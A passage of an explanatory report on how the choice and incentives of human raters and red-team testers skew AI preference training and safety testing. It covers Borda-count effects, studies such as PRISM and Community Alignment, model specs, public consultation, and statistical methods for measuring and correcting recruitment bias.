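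It can do more harm when an answer matters much more to some people than to others. In their example, a company trains a chatbot to advise high school students on college admissions, and most of the students who give feedback come from high-income families. These students would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less.

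Suppose this information is worth 10 points to a low-income student and costs a high-income student 1 point of annoyance. If 80 percent of students have high incomes, mentioning the grant has an average benefit of 1.2 points (0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1). But 80 percent of the choices go against mentioning it, and the reward gap is −1.39. Recruiting a perfectly representative pool wouldn't fix this, because a comparison records which answer someone prefers but not how much they care.

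Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, however many there are. They warn that it could be dangerous for developers to simply favour whoever feels most strongly.

When there are more than two answers, the reward model ranks them by what voting theorists call a Borda count, the average share of comparisons that an answer wins against the others. (The proof assumes unlimited data and that all pairs are compared equally often.) Suppose 60 percent of raters rank three answers in the order A, B, C and the other 40 percent rank them B, C, A.

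| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | | 20% |

B gets the highest score even though most raters prefer A. B may be a sensible compromise, since it is nobody's last choice. But A would have won if the developer had left out C.

The Borda count also gives raters a reason to lie. If A's supporters claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40 percent and A would win. A campaigner who joins an annotation project to change the model has more reason to try this than someone who rates answers for an hourly wage and has to pass agreement checks. How often raters lie this way is unknown.

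### Evidence that different people prefer different answers

An early study, *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), compared models' answers to 1,498 Pew Research Center poll questions with Americans' answers. Models trained on human feedback tended to express only the dominant view of certain groups. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, for example, showed more than 99 percent approval of Joe Biden. Developers retired that generation of models long ago, and multiple-choice polls are unlike most conversations with a chatbot.

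For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues paid 1,500 people on Prolific £9 an hour in late 2023 to talk to 21 models and rate the replies. The participants came from 75 countries and held 8,011 conversations. They all spoke English, and the pool leaned towards white, Western and educated people despite quotas for each region.

The models' rankings depended on who rated them. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among US participants than overall. A small Llama model from Meta fell seven places in Asia, and a small model from the French company Mistral rose seven places in Africa. Some of these differences are probably noise, because even random samples of 100 participants produced quite different rankings. Rankings also depended on the subject of the conversation, with Claude 2 doing better in open-ended conversations than in controversial ones and a small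 open model called Zephyr doing the opposite.

Kirk and colleagues then simulated what would happen if a small group chose one model for everyone. They repeatedly drew groups of raters from their US and British samples, picked the model each group rated highest, and calculated how well that model suited other people. Small groups were more likely than large ones to pick a model that suited the population poorly. In the US sample, a group of 100 men generally made worse choices for the population than a representative group of 100.

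Groups of 100 white Americans seemed to make slightly better choices for the population as a whole than representative groups did, but worse ones for people who weren't white. A developer that checked only average satisfaction would therefore have seen no problem with an all-white pool. The groups chose between finished models and didn't train new ones, so the experiment can't show how large these effects would be after training.

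No choice of raters would have satisfied everyone. Even the most popular model in the US sample had only a 45 percent chance of being someone's favourite when it appeared with three others, compared with 25 percent if favourites were picked at random.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), by researchers mainly at Meta, is the largest of these studies. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and matched each national sample to the population on characteristics such as age, gender, education and region. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as for travel advice, and chose one of four answers to each in their own language.

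The researchers had a model generate three of the answers and curated them by hand, so that one was balanced and the other two expressed opposite values. One scale ran from religion and tradition to reason and social change, and the other from economic and physical security to individual self-expression. In every country, people's average choices clustered around the middle, but a substantial share fell in each of the four corners. The 21 models' answers varied much less. In English, almost all of them leaned towards reason and self-expression, a range that covered only 41 percent of the human scores.

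This doesn't mean people disliked 59 percent of the models' answers. The main analysis left out every case where someone chose the fourth answer, an ordinary Llama reply, so it may understate how content people were with what models already offer. The study also can't show that skewed pools of raters made the models so alike, since the models' original training text or their developers' rules could have done so.

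### When every answer is too similar

A model can't learn much from a varied pool of raters if the answers they compare are nearly identical. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would like a reply that mentions their faith, but they can't show that preference if all four answers are secular.

The problem seems to be common. When a model wrote four answers independently, on average only 15 percent of the sets included an answer with traditional values, and 30 percent included one that emphasised security. Asking the model for four answers that "represent diverse values" raised these figures to 60 and 53 percent.

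To test whether this affects training, Zhang and colleagues had an AI judge choose answers according to one set of values at a time, then trained models on those choices. With ordinary answers, the trained models expressed the chosen values hardly any better than before. With the more varied answers, they beat the original models about 70 to 90 percent of the time. The judge agreed with hand-labelled choices only 86 percent of the time on one scale of values and 78 percent on the other. But the same judge made the choices in both cases, so the difference in results came from the answers it had to choose between. A developer could therefore pay to recruit religious raters and still learn very little about what they want if it shows them only ordinary answers.

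The researchers used the second method to collect a new dataset, Community Alignment. They paid annotators $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education. The table compares Community Alignment with PRISM and an early Anthropic dataset, using averages calculated from the totals.

| Dataset | Comparisons | Raters | Average per rater | Not in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's early dataset | 169,352 | 115 | 1,473 | 0% |
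| PRISM | 27,172 | 1,500 | 18 | 1% |
| Community Alignment | 233,319 | 3,603 | 65 | 66% |

Anthropic's total looks large, but it records the tastes of only 115 people.

### How much a rater's group explains

Most disagreement between raters occurs within groups. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, people in the same country often had opposite preferences. In PRISM, people who asked models matching questions still differed in which replies they liked. One such cluster of questions, about whether God exists, came from seven religious and seven non-religious people. The contractors who rated answers for InstructGPT disagreed with each other 27 percent of the time, even though they had all passed the same screening.

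This weakens the case for worrying about a pool's demographics. In the STAR study, members of a targeted group judged that the chatbot had broken its hate speech rule in 50 percent of cases, compared with 41 percent for raters outside the group. If the two groups were equally large, group membership would explain less than 1 percent of the variance in individual judgments. A pool drawn entirely from one group would misestimate the overall share by only 4.5 percentage points. In a choice between two answers, an error that size could change the winner only if opinion was almost evenly divided.

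The gap assumed in the painkiller example was much larger, at 50 points, with age explaining about a quarter of the variation in users' choices. Gaps that large may exist on particular subjects, such as religion or medicine, but they shouldn't be assumed for ordinary requests. Small gaps can still add up if a developer trains on many close decisions that all lean the same way.

If age, gender and country explain little of what people prefer, a pool of raters that matches the population on all three can still have an unrepresentative mix of preferences, much as weighting failed to correct the Norwegian survey.

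A comparison between PRISM and Chatbot Arena, the public voting site, is consistent with this. OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM than on Chatbot Arena, while open models such as Zephyr did significantly better. PRISM paid its participants and steered them towards values and controversy, whereas Chatbot Arena's visitors volunteered and often asked about coding. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the questions, the people or their incentives could explain the difference, but their data can't separate these explanations.

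### The same kind of raters, a different screen

Task design can change the results as much as the choice of raters can. For *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) hired 917 Americans on Prolific to label 3,000 tweets as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. They randomly assigned each person to one of five layouts, so the groups should have held similar opinions.

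| Layout | Hate speech | Offensive language |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% |

The layouts differed by up to 6.7 percentage points for hate speech and 7.4 for offensive language. These gaps are close to the nine-point gap between groups in STAR, although the two studies used different material. When people went through the whole batch twice, they used each label more often if it came first. Kern and colleagues suggest that tiredness may have lowered the quality of the second round.

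The differences carried over into models that the researchers trained on the labels. These models' predictions about offensive language agreed with each other at between 0.68 and 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement. But the effect on accuracy was modest, and models did no better on labels from the layout they were trained on than on labels from the others.

Labelling tweets isn't the same as comparing chatbot answers, so the sizes of these effects may not transfer. The experiment still shows how easily a developer could mistake the effect of a screen's layout for a difference in raters' values, for example if it hired graduates through one company and nurses through another, and the two companies used different screens. Kern and colleagues suspect that most projects use the single screen because it takes fewer clicks. In their experiment, that screen also produced the fewest reports of hate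 speech and offensive language.

### Whether written principles make the pool less important

Developers increasingly write down how they want a model to behave and have a second model apply those principles. In this method, called AI feedback, the second model reads two answers and picks the one that better fits the principles, a choice a person would otherwise have made. Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that Anthropic uses its written principles, which it calls a constitution, to rank responses and produce synthetic training data. On its web page for *Claude’s Constitution*, Anthropic calls the document "the final authority on our vision for Claude".

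If principles now guide much of the model's training, the make-up of the rater pool should matter less. A developer could add a principle that its college-advising model should mention financial aid to anyone who might qualify, and low-income students would benefit even if they were a small minority of raters. Anyone can also read a published principle and object to it, which is hard to do with a hundred thousand anonymous choices.

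The argument is strongest where a principle clearly settles the matter. A ban on helping people build biological weapons doesn't depend on whether the raters are graduates or shop workers. But many principles need interpretation. For example, OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, included the instruction to "generally fulfill requests from any point on the opinion spectrum". OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) acknowledges that this instruction can be read in many ways, which could lead to different rankings of the same answers.

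The model that applies the principles may also have learned from human raters. For that project, OpenAI built a judge that ranked answers according to the Model Spec. The company says it had earlier trained the judge on data related to human preferences, which "likely influences its interpretation". In the painkiller example, a judge that had learned from the younger raters might interpret "helpful" as answering immediately. Their preference would then still shape the model after the developer had replaced them. AI feedback therefore doesn't necessarily remove an old skew, though how often this happens is an open question.

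The latest Model Spec leaves more to the model's judgment. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised it around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to handle situations that their instructions don't address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the update also dropped most of the detailed style guidance.

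Dropping these rules doesn't automatically give raters more influence. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that some older rules made up for the limits of weaker models, such as the instruction to show their work on difficult calculations, which newer models learn to do through training. But a model still has to learn from some source how long or cautious its answers should be. If that training uses ratings, the raters' tastes could matter most on subjects where written guidance is thinnest.

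Hard cases raise the same problem. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach the model how to make difficult decisions. A judge has to rely most on what it learned elsewhere when making those decisions.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec and is testing new ways to teach them its values. Outsiders can't tell from the Spec how much human ratings still count, because OpenAI deliberately leaves out the details of its training. To measure this, a developer would have to train copies of a model on the same principles with ratings from different pools of raters, then compare the results. Until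 someone publishes such a test, the most reasonable view is that principles reduce the raters' influence more where the rules are clear than on tone, detail and difficult judgments.

### Who writes and tests the principles

The people who write these documents are a far more selected group than any pool of raters. In the January edition of Claude's constitution, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) name five people as authors, along with several Claude models and many other contributors, and thank external reviewers. ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude* mentions experts in law, psychology and philosophy, and Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026) adds that the outside experts worked in areas where AI models pose higher risks.

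At OpenAI, any employee can comment on the Model Spec or propose a change. Dozens have contributed text, and a group from across the company approves the final version. This process includes lawyers and policy staff as well as engineers, but the same company hired them all. Someone like Lindiwe, the hospital pharmacist in Durban, can send feedback but can't approve anything.

A small group of model spec authors isn't necessarily a problem in the way that a small pool of raters is, because authors can deliberately consider people unlike themselves and explain their reasons, while raters report their own preferences. Authors can still overlook needs that none of them has encountered. They also have little independent guidance on how to write a spec, according to *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026).

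In March 2026, OpenAI also released Model Spec Evals, a set of scenarios meant to cover as many of the Spec's statements as possible. OpenAI found that newer models follow the Spec more closely, though it notes that a small part of the improvement comes from judging older models by newer rules. The tests check only whether a model follows the principles, so they can't show whether the public would have chosen them.

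### Asking the public

In 2025, OpenAI consulted about 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States, to find out what the public would choose. Participants had to be able to read English, but they could explain their choices in their own language. Lindiwe might have qualified, since she reads English and OpenAI included people in South Africa. But OpenAI selected the prompts that participants judged, so she could have taken part without seeing the Zulu medical advice that worries her.

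Participants ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts and gave their reasons, without reading the Model Spec. OpenAI's AI judge ranked the same answers according to the Spec and agreed with them about 80 percent of the time. The disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80 percent figure is weaker support for the Spec than it seems, because the judge had already learned from human preference data and might have agreed with people quite often without the Spec. OpenAI could have tested this by having the same judge rank the answers without the Spec, or with a deliberately different one. The figure also averages easy questions with the contested ones, where public input is most useful.

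OpenAI then used an AI model and a researcher's reading of the participants' reasons to turn the disagreements into proposed changes. Its internal reviewers adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. They had some good reasons to overrule participants, who judged one conversation at a time and weren't asked to consider risks such as mass political manipulation. But OpenAI never showed participants the final proposals, so it couldn't confirm that it had understood their views. It also warned that it was less likely to adopt changes to its highest-level rules, so the public can mainly influence the defaults.

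OpenAI acknowledges that the English requirement and its other criteria introduced selection bias. A larger survey wouldn't automatically avoid this. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) describes asking 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries what they wanted from AI. That is about 80 times as many people as OpenAI consulted, but it left out anyone who didn't use Claude, including people who had given up on chatbots after getting bad advice. The question was also broader, and Anthropic can't learn how Claude should answer a question about painkillers from people saying they want more free time.

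With the October 2026 update, OpenAI asked the public where they disagree with the new Spec's balance. An open invitation has no English test or quota, but people have to know the Spec exists and care enough to read it. Leverage-salience theory predicts that most replies will come from people with a strong interest in AI or a particular complaint. Their objections could still be valuable, because a single reader can point out a badly written rule, but the number of people who object to a rule would be a poor guide to how many users dislike it.

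## How to measure and reduce the skew

To tell who is missing from its pool, a developer needs records of where people dropped out, as well as data on those who took part. Totals are enough for these records if the developer wants to protect people's privacy. In this made-up example, a developer invites 400 security testers and 400 pharmacists to look for dangerous medical advice. The last two columns show how many people remain after each step.

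| Step | What to record | Security testers | Pharmacists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hear of the offer | Where the invitation went and how many people opened it | 240 | 100 |
| Be eligible | Which rule excluded each applicant | 200 | 50 |
| Accept | Who agreed to the terms, and why others refused | 120 | 40 |
| Keep working | Each person's hours and attempts, and when they stopped | 80 | 30 |
| Have a report counted | Every report, including rejected ones, and the reason for each decision | 40 | 3 |

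The developer lost most of the pharmacists because they never opened the invitation, didn't meet the entry rules or wrote reports that its staff rejected. The last row alone can't distinguish these losses from a lack of interest. Of the eligible pharmacists, 80 percent accepted the terms, compared with 60 percent of the security testers, and the pharmacists were also more likely to keep working. The developer would probably gain more by reaching more pharmacists and helping them write reports than by offering a bigger prize.

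The developer should also keep the exact wording of the offer and the instructions. Feffer and colleagues found that some publications mention red-teaming without describing the instructions. They list incentives as one of 13 ways in which exercises differ. These incentives range from fixed payments and prizes to appeals to help make AI safer. But their simulations couldn't test the effect of these incentives, because the attackers were AI models.

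### Comparisons that need no experiment

If a developer knows whom it invited, it can look up public information about the people who didn't take part. Grace, Stewart and colleagues did this in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Only 15 percent of those they contacted took part. They compared random samples of 369 people who responded and 589 who didn't. Researchers in industry were 61 percent as likely to respond as the average person invited, and those with at least 1,000 citations were 69 percent as likely.

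They then checked whether such traits were related to people's forecasts. Most made little difference, but people who had studied in Asia expected machines to outperform humans at every task 11 years earlier than others did. A developer could make the same comparison for the security professionals it invites to a private bounty, many of whom have public profiles. The comparison would work less well for traits that profiles rarely mention, such as speaking Zulu.

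Another method uses late joiners as a clue to what people who never joined are like. *A Nonresponse Bias Correction using Nonrandom Followup* (Harris, Eckhardt and Goldfarb, 2025) applies it to a survey asking University of Wisconsin–Madison students whether they intended to become entrepreneurs. About 16 percent of the students surveyed responded in an average term.

| | Answered the first request | Answered later | Corrected estimate for all students |
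|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 37.5% | 36.3% | 35.4% |
| Women | 16.6% | 17.9% | 20.3% |

The method places students on a scale of willingness to respond. The most willing answer the first request, and each reminder brings in slightly less willing students. Men who answered later were slightly less interested in entrepreneurship and women slightly more, so the model extends both trends to the students who never answered. This reduces the estimated gap in interest between men and women from 20 percentage points to 15.

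The correction assumes that neither the reminders nor the passing of time changes people's answers, and that the trend continues in a particular mathematical form among people who never answer. With three or more requests, researchers can partly test these assumptions by using answers to the first two to predict the later ones. Harris and colleagues found no significant departure from their predictions. But the test covers only people who eventually responded, and the correction has to estimate everyone else's answers from differences of about one point between early and late answers. In the Norwegian survey, reminders and money attracted very different people, so placing everyone on a single scale of willingness can mislead.

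For preference annotation, a developer could have early and late joiners rate the same set of answers. This comparison is harder in a bounty. Early testers may have reported the easy faults before others join, so late joiners could find fewer without being worse testers. The developer can still compare traits that don't change during the bounty, such as profession and native language, or give late joiners an unpatched copy of the model.

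### Testing different offers at random

These comparisons can show that a pool is skewed, but not whether a different offer would have changed who joined. To find out, a developer could randomly send each person on a list of potential testers one of three invitations to the same red-teaming exercise. One would offer cash, another would offer public credit, and the third would explain how the work protects patients. Random assignment should make the three groups similar at the start. The developer could then compare who joins from each group and what they report.

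Suppose it wants to know whether the offer affects the share of participants whose first valid report concerns a language other than English. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares under two offers, the number of participants needed for each is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if it exists (its power). For shares of 30 and 45 percent, n is about 160. If one in five people accepts, the developer has to send 800 invitations per offer, or 2,400 in all. Comparing all three pairs of offers raises the risk of a false alarm, and a standard correction for this increases n to about 213 participants per offer.

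Detecting a smaller difference, such as 30 percent versus 35 percent, would take about 1,370 participants per offer, which few red-teaming programmes could recruit. The calculation counts each person once, because forty reports from one Zulu speaker reveal little about whom the offer attracts.

The developer should compare counts as well as percentages. If 30 percent of the 240 people who accept the cash offer report a fault in another language, and 45 percent of the 160 who accept the mission offer do, each group has 72 people who reported one. To measure coverage, the developer could plant known faults in a test version of the model and count how many each group finds.

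Any difference could still come partly from effort, because people who expect cash may work harder. The developer could avoid most of this by telling everyone, once they have joined, that they will receive both the cash and the credit. Nobody would get less than the invitation promised, and the remaining differences would mostly come from who joined. The Zambian experiment with health workers also treated all recruits alike once they had joined. But this approach might work only once on a platform where testers talk to each other.

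Researchers have already randomised recruitment on a much larger scale. Myers and Tham (2023) emailed 131,672 American professors a survey about research funding for *Money, Time, and Grant Design*. They randomly offered each professor no incentive, a chance to win a gift card, a vote on which charities would receive a donation, or both incentives, and randomly sent zero, one or two reminders. About 1.9 percent of professors who got no incentive and no reminder completed the survey, compared with 4.5 percent of those who got both incentives and both reminders. The reminders made much more difference than the incentives, so a developer should probably try a second email before raising the prize.

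Myers and Tham used these differences to estimate how likely each professor was to respond, then used that estimate to correct their results for hidden differences between the professors who answered and those who didn't. The correction assumes that people's sensitivity to incentives and reminders is unrelated to what the survey measures. Randomising also reduced the number of responses. If everyone had received the strongest treatment, about 5,900 professors would have answered instead of 4,388. A red team could limit this loss by testing the offers on a first wave and sending the best one to everyone else.

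At the overall response rate of 3.3 percent, anyone planning a test would need to send about 4,800 invitations for each offer to get 160 participants.

Hsieh and Kocielnik (2016) ran the experiment closest to the proposed test in *You Get Who You Pay for*. They paid workers on Mechanical Turk $1 to answer questions about their values, then invited them to an optional brainstorming task, so they also knew the values of people who turned the task down. In their second experiment, they randomly assigned each person one of seven offers: no reward, or a fixed payment, lottery or charity donation at one of two levels.

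Lotteries attracted people who valued independence and new experiences, while donations attracted people who cared more about the welfare of others. The people who came for the lottery also produced more ideas. A reward can therefore change the results by changing who joins. But everyone in the study already did paid online tasks, and the study's task, thinking of unusual uses for a coin, differs greatly from testing medical advice.

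Comparing only response rates would miss such effects. Before their main survey, Grace and colleagues offered one pilot group $50 or an equivalent donation and another group nothing. The group offered the reward responded at a substantially higher rate, so the researchers offered it to everyone.

### Giving underrepresented raters more weight

A developer that knows how its raters differ from its users can give some ratings more weight. Each group's weight is its share of users divided by its share of raters. In the earlier painkiller example, younger people made up 80 percent of the raters but only half of the users. A younger person's rating should therefore be weighted by 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625, and an older person's by 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5. Applying these weights reduces the share of choices for the immediate answer from 60 to 45 percent, which matches what users prefer.

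The weighted result is less precise, because it depends heavily on a small number of ratings. Statisticians estimate the effective number of ratings by squaring the sum of the weights and dividing by the sum of the squared weights. For 1,000 ratings:

1,000² / (800 × 0.625² + 200 × 2.5²) = 640

The 1,000 ratings carry about as much information as 640 from a representative pool. If older people made up only 5 percent of the raters, the figure would fall to 190. It would be lower still if a few people had supplied most of the older group's ratings.

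Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Position*, give the example of a cyclist who is annoyed by cars in bike lanes, and who may therefore be both keener to label photos of parking violations and quicker to see a violation. They borrow three remedies from survey research. A developer could recruit people with more varied motives, train annotators to judge more alike, or weight their answers. Training makes sense for parking violations, but in preference annotation it could remove the differences in taste that the developer wants to measure.

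The 2024 paper left weighting to be tested in later work. In *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested a form of weighting that copies ratings from underrepresented groups until the groups' proportions match the target population. Using real tweets and adjusted versions of the tweets' human labels, they simulated a population with equal numbers of strict and lenient annotators. A skewed pool supplied six lenient labels and three strict ones for each tweet, so PAIR counted each strict label twice.

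The researchers trained models on the labels and compared each model's predicted probability that a tweet was offensive with the share of the original annotators who had called it offensive. The more the two types of annotator differed, the less accurate these probabilities were for models trained on the skewed pool. PAIR removed most of this problem but hardly changed how often the models gave the right yes-or-no answer, since lowering a probability from 80 to 70 percent still leaves the answer at yes. Reward models could benefit more than these classifiers, because the size of the difference between two scores affects how strongly training favours one answer.

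PAIR did not improve predictions of hate speech across all the tweets, possibly because few of them counted as hate speech. The results were more promising for tweets on which the original annotators were almost evenly divided. The simulation was also an easy test, because the researchers knew each annotator's type and made that the only difference between them. In practice, developers usually know only traits such as age and country, which often explain little of what people prefer. Some crowdworkers give false answers about themselves to protect their privacy.

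A developer must also decide whom the weights should represent, which Eckman (2025) lists as an open problem. If older people stopped using a chatbot because it gave hasty medical advice, weighting the ratings to match its remaining users would give older people's preferences even less influence.

Weighting can't reveal a fault that nobody looked for, because there is no report to weight. Weights could help a developer decide which reported faults to fix first, but finding new ones would require recruiting or instructing testers differently.

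The Good-Turing estimate can suggest whether the current testers have more to find. If 40 of 200 valid reports describe faults that nobody else reported, the next valid report has roughly a 20 percent chance of describing a new one. The estimate applies only to similar testers working in the same way, so a figure close to zero would be a good reason to stop paying the same people but would not show that the model is safe.

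### Reserving places and paying for time

Quotas are the most direct way to include a group that a developer knows is missing, but at most they guarantee how many people from that group take part. PRISM's quotas and STAR's recruitment targets both left some groups underrepresented. A quota may also be filled by the people who are easiest to reach. For example, a quota for Zulu speakers may be filled by those who already work in technology.

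Quotas for small groups are especially vulnerable to false claims. Suppose 100 of 10,000 applicants speak Zulu, and 2 percent of the other 9,900 say they do to get a place. The 198 false claims would outnumber the 100 true ones. A short conversation in Zulu would expose most of them, though it would take staff time. Choosing people for a language or skill that the work requires is also easier to justify than choosing them by ethnicity.

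Guaranteed pay for time would help people who can't risk working for nothing. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) reports a survey of crowdworkers about what would encourage them to join a study with several sessions. About 82 percent chose some form of payment, and the most popular option was payment after each session. This supports regular pay over a single prize at the end, but the respondents already did paid online work and may have different priorities from other potential participants, such as hospital pharmacists.

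Paying for time can be expensive. At $40 an hour, the work done in Anthropic's invited bounty would have cost about $189,000, roughly twice what the company paid out. The developer would also have a stronger reason to screen applicants, which could exclude the newcomers it hoped to attract. A fixed wage may also weaken the incentive to do good work. *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* describes experiments in which bonuses for good work improved quality on some tasks but not on others. A developer could compromise by paying everyone for the first five hours and then offering rewards for valid faults.

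Guaranteed pay may matter most for people who test a model for prejudice against their own group. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) links participants' emotional strain to goals that defined success only as collecting discriminatory answers. Testers paid for their time can stop after a distressing conversation without losing the day's income. The paper also recommends telling people about the likely harms and benefits before they enrol, which could put some people off. Grace and colleagues kept their invitation vague so that people wouldn't join because of their opinions about AI, but a developer can't fairly use a vague invitation to avoid putting people off with the risks.

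### Directing rewards and recruitment to neglected faults

A developer could reserve part of its budget for neglected types of failure. For example, it could set aside $20,000 of a $100,000 fund for reports of dangerous medical advice in languages other than English, so these reports don't compete with impressive technical attacks. Google's experience suggests that testers move towards better-paid targets, but the experiments on novelty pay give little reason to expect existing testers to find unfamiliar faults just because the reward is higher. The developer would therefore also need to try to reach new people.

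The fund could also create a new skew. Experienced bounty hunters might translate their usual attacks into Zulu and claim most of the money before pharmacists finish their first reports. The developer would need judges who understand both medicine and Zulu, and it might have to leave money unspent if nobody found a serious fault. Its staff also can't name a category they have never thought of, so part of the fund should be open to suggestions from testers.

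Local recruitment can reach people who would never see the developer's own announcement. Singapore's exercise used partner institutes in nine countries, and Kennedy and colleagues argue that public exercises can draw on knowledge of local norms that in-house teams lack. Neither source compares the results with those of an open call in the same countries. Working with partners takes time and money, and a university partner will probably find academics more easily than shop workers. An email from a pharmacists' association in Durban might be enough to reach Lindiwe. A developer could test whether local recruitment changes who applies by randomly choosing which local associations receive the invitation first.

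Promising not to sue testers costs little compared with raising prizes. The best evidence that it would help is the survey of HackerOne's leading testers, some of whom had kept quiet about vulnerabilities for fear of legal trouble. The survey doesn't show whether such a promise would attract different people. The promise needs clear limits, because it could make it harder to act against someone who uses testing as cover for an attack. It also wouldn't protect testers from other companies or their own employers, and it would be easier to rely on for people with access to a lawyer. Withholding protection from half of the testers as an experiment would be unfair, but a developer could protect everyone and randomly vary how prominently the invitation mentions it.

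### Mixed rewards and unequal pay

Letting people choose between cash, public credit and a donation could attract a wider range of people than any one of them alone. Hsieh and Kocielnik recommend diverse rewards for this reason, but their experiments mainly tested whom each reward attracts. Choice also helps when some people can't accept money. Grace and colleagues had to warn researchers in some countries that only a donation would be available.

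The form of public credit also affects participation. In *Quizz* (2015), a study of people who answered online quizzes, a leaderboard for the past week led to more participation than an all-time one, which showed higher scores. A weekly leaderboard would give newcomers to a red-teaming contest a better chance of being noticed, though it would still favour people with free time every week. Showing people the correct answer increased participation more than any other feature of the quizzes. Developers could similarly tell testers why they accepted or rejected a report, which would take staff time but might keep people who don't care about leaderboards. Public credit should also be optional, since someone like Lindiwe may not want her hospital to know she took part.

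Several of these measures could lead a developer to pay people different amounts for similar work. Community Alignment, for example, varied its pay by country and education. A single worldwide rate would attract different kinds of workers in different countries. Adjusting pay to local wages could make the national pools more comparable, but it sounds less fair, because someone in Durban would earn less than someone in New York for judging the same answer.

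The reason for a pay difference matters. Paying Lindiwe more because she can check drug interactions in Zulu rewards a skill the work needs, and any tester with that skill could earn the same. Paying her more for belonging to an underrepresented group would encourage false claims of membership and might seem unfair to other testers. If the main obstacle is the cost of taking part, the developer could keep the hourly rate equal and pay for childcare, internet access or help writing reports in English.
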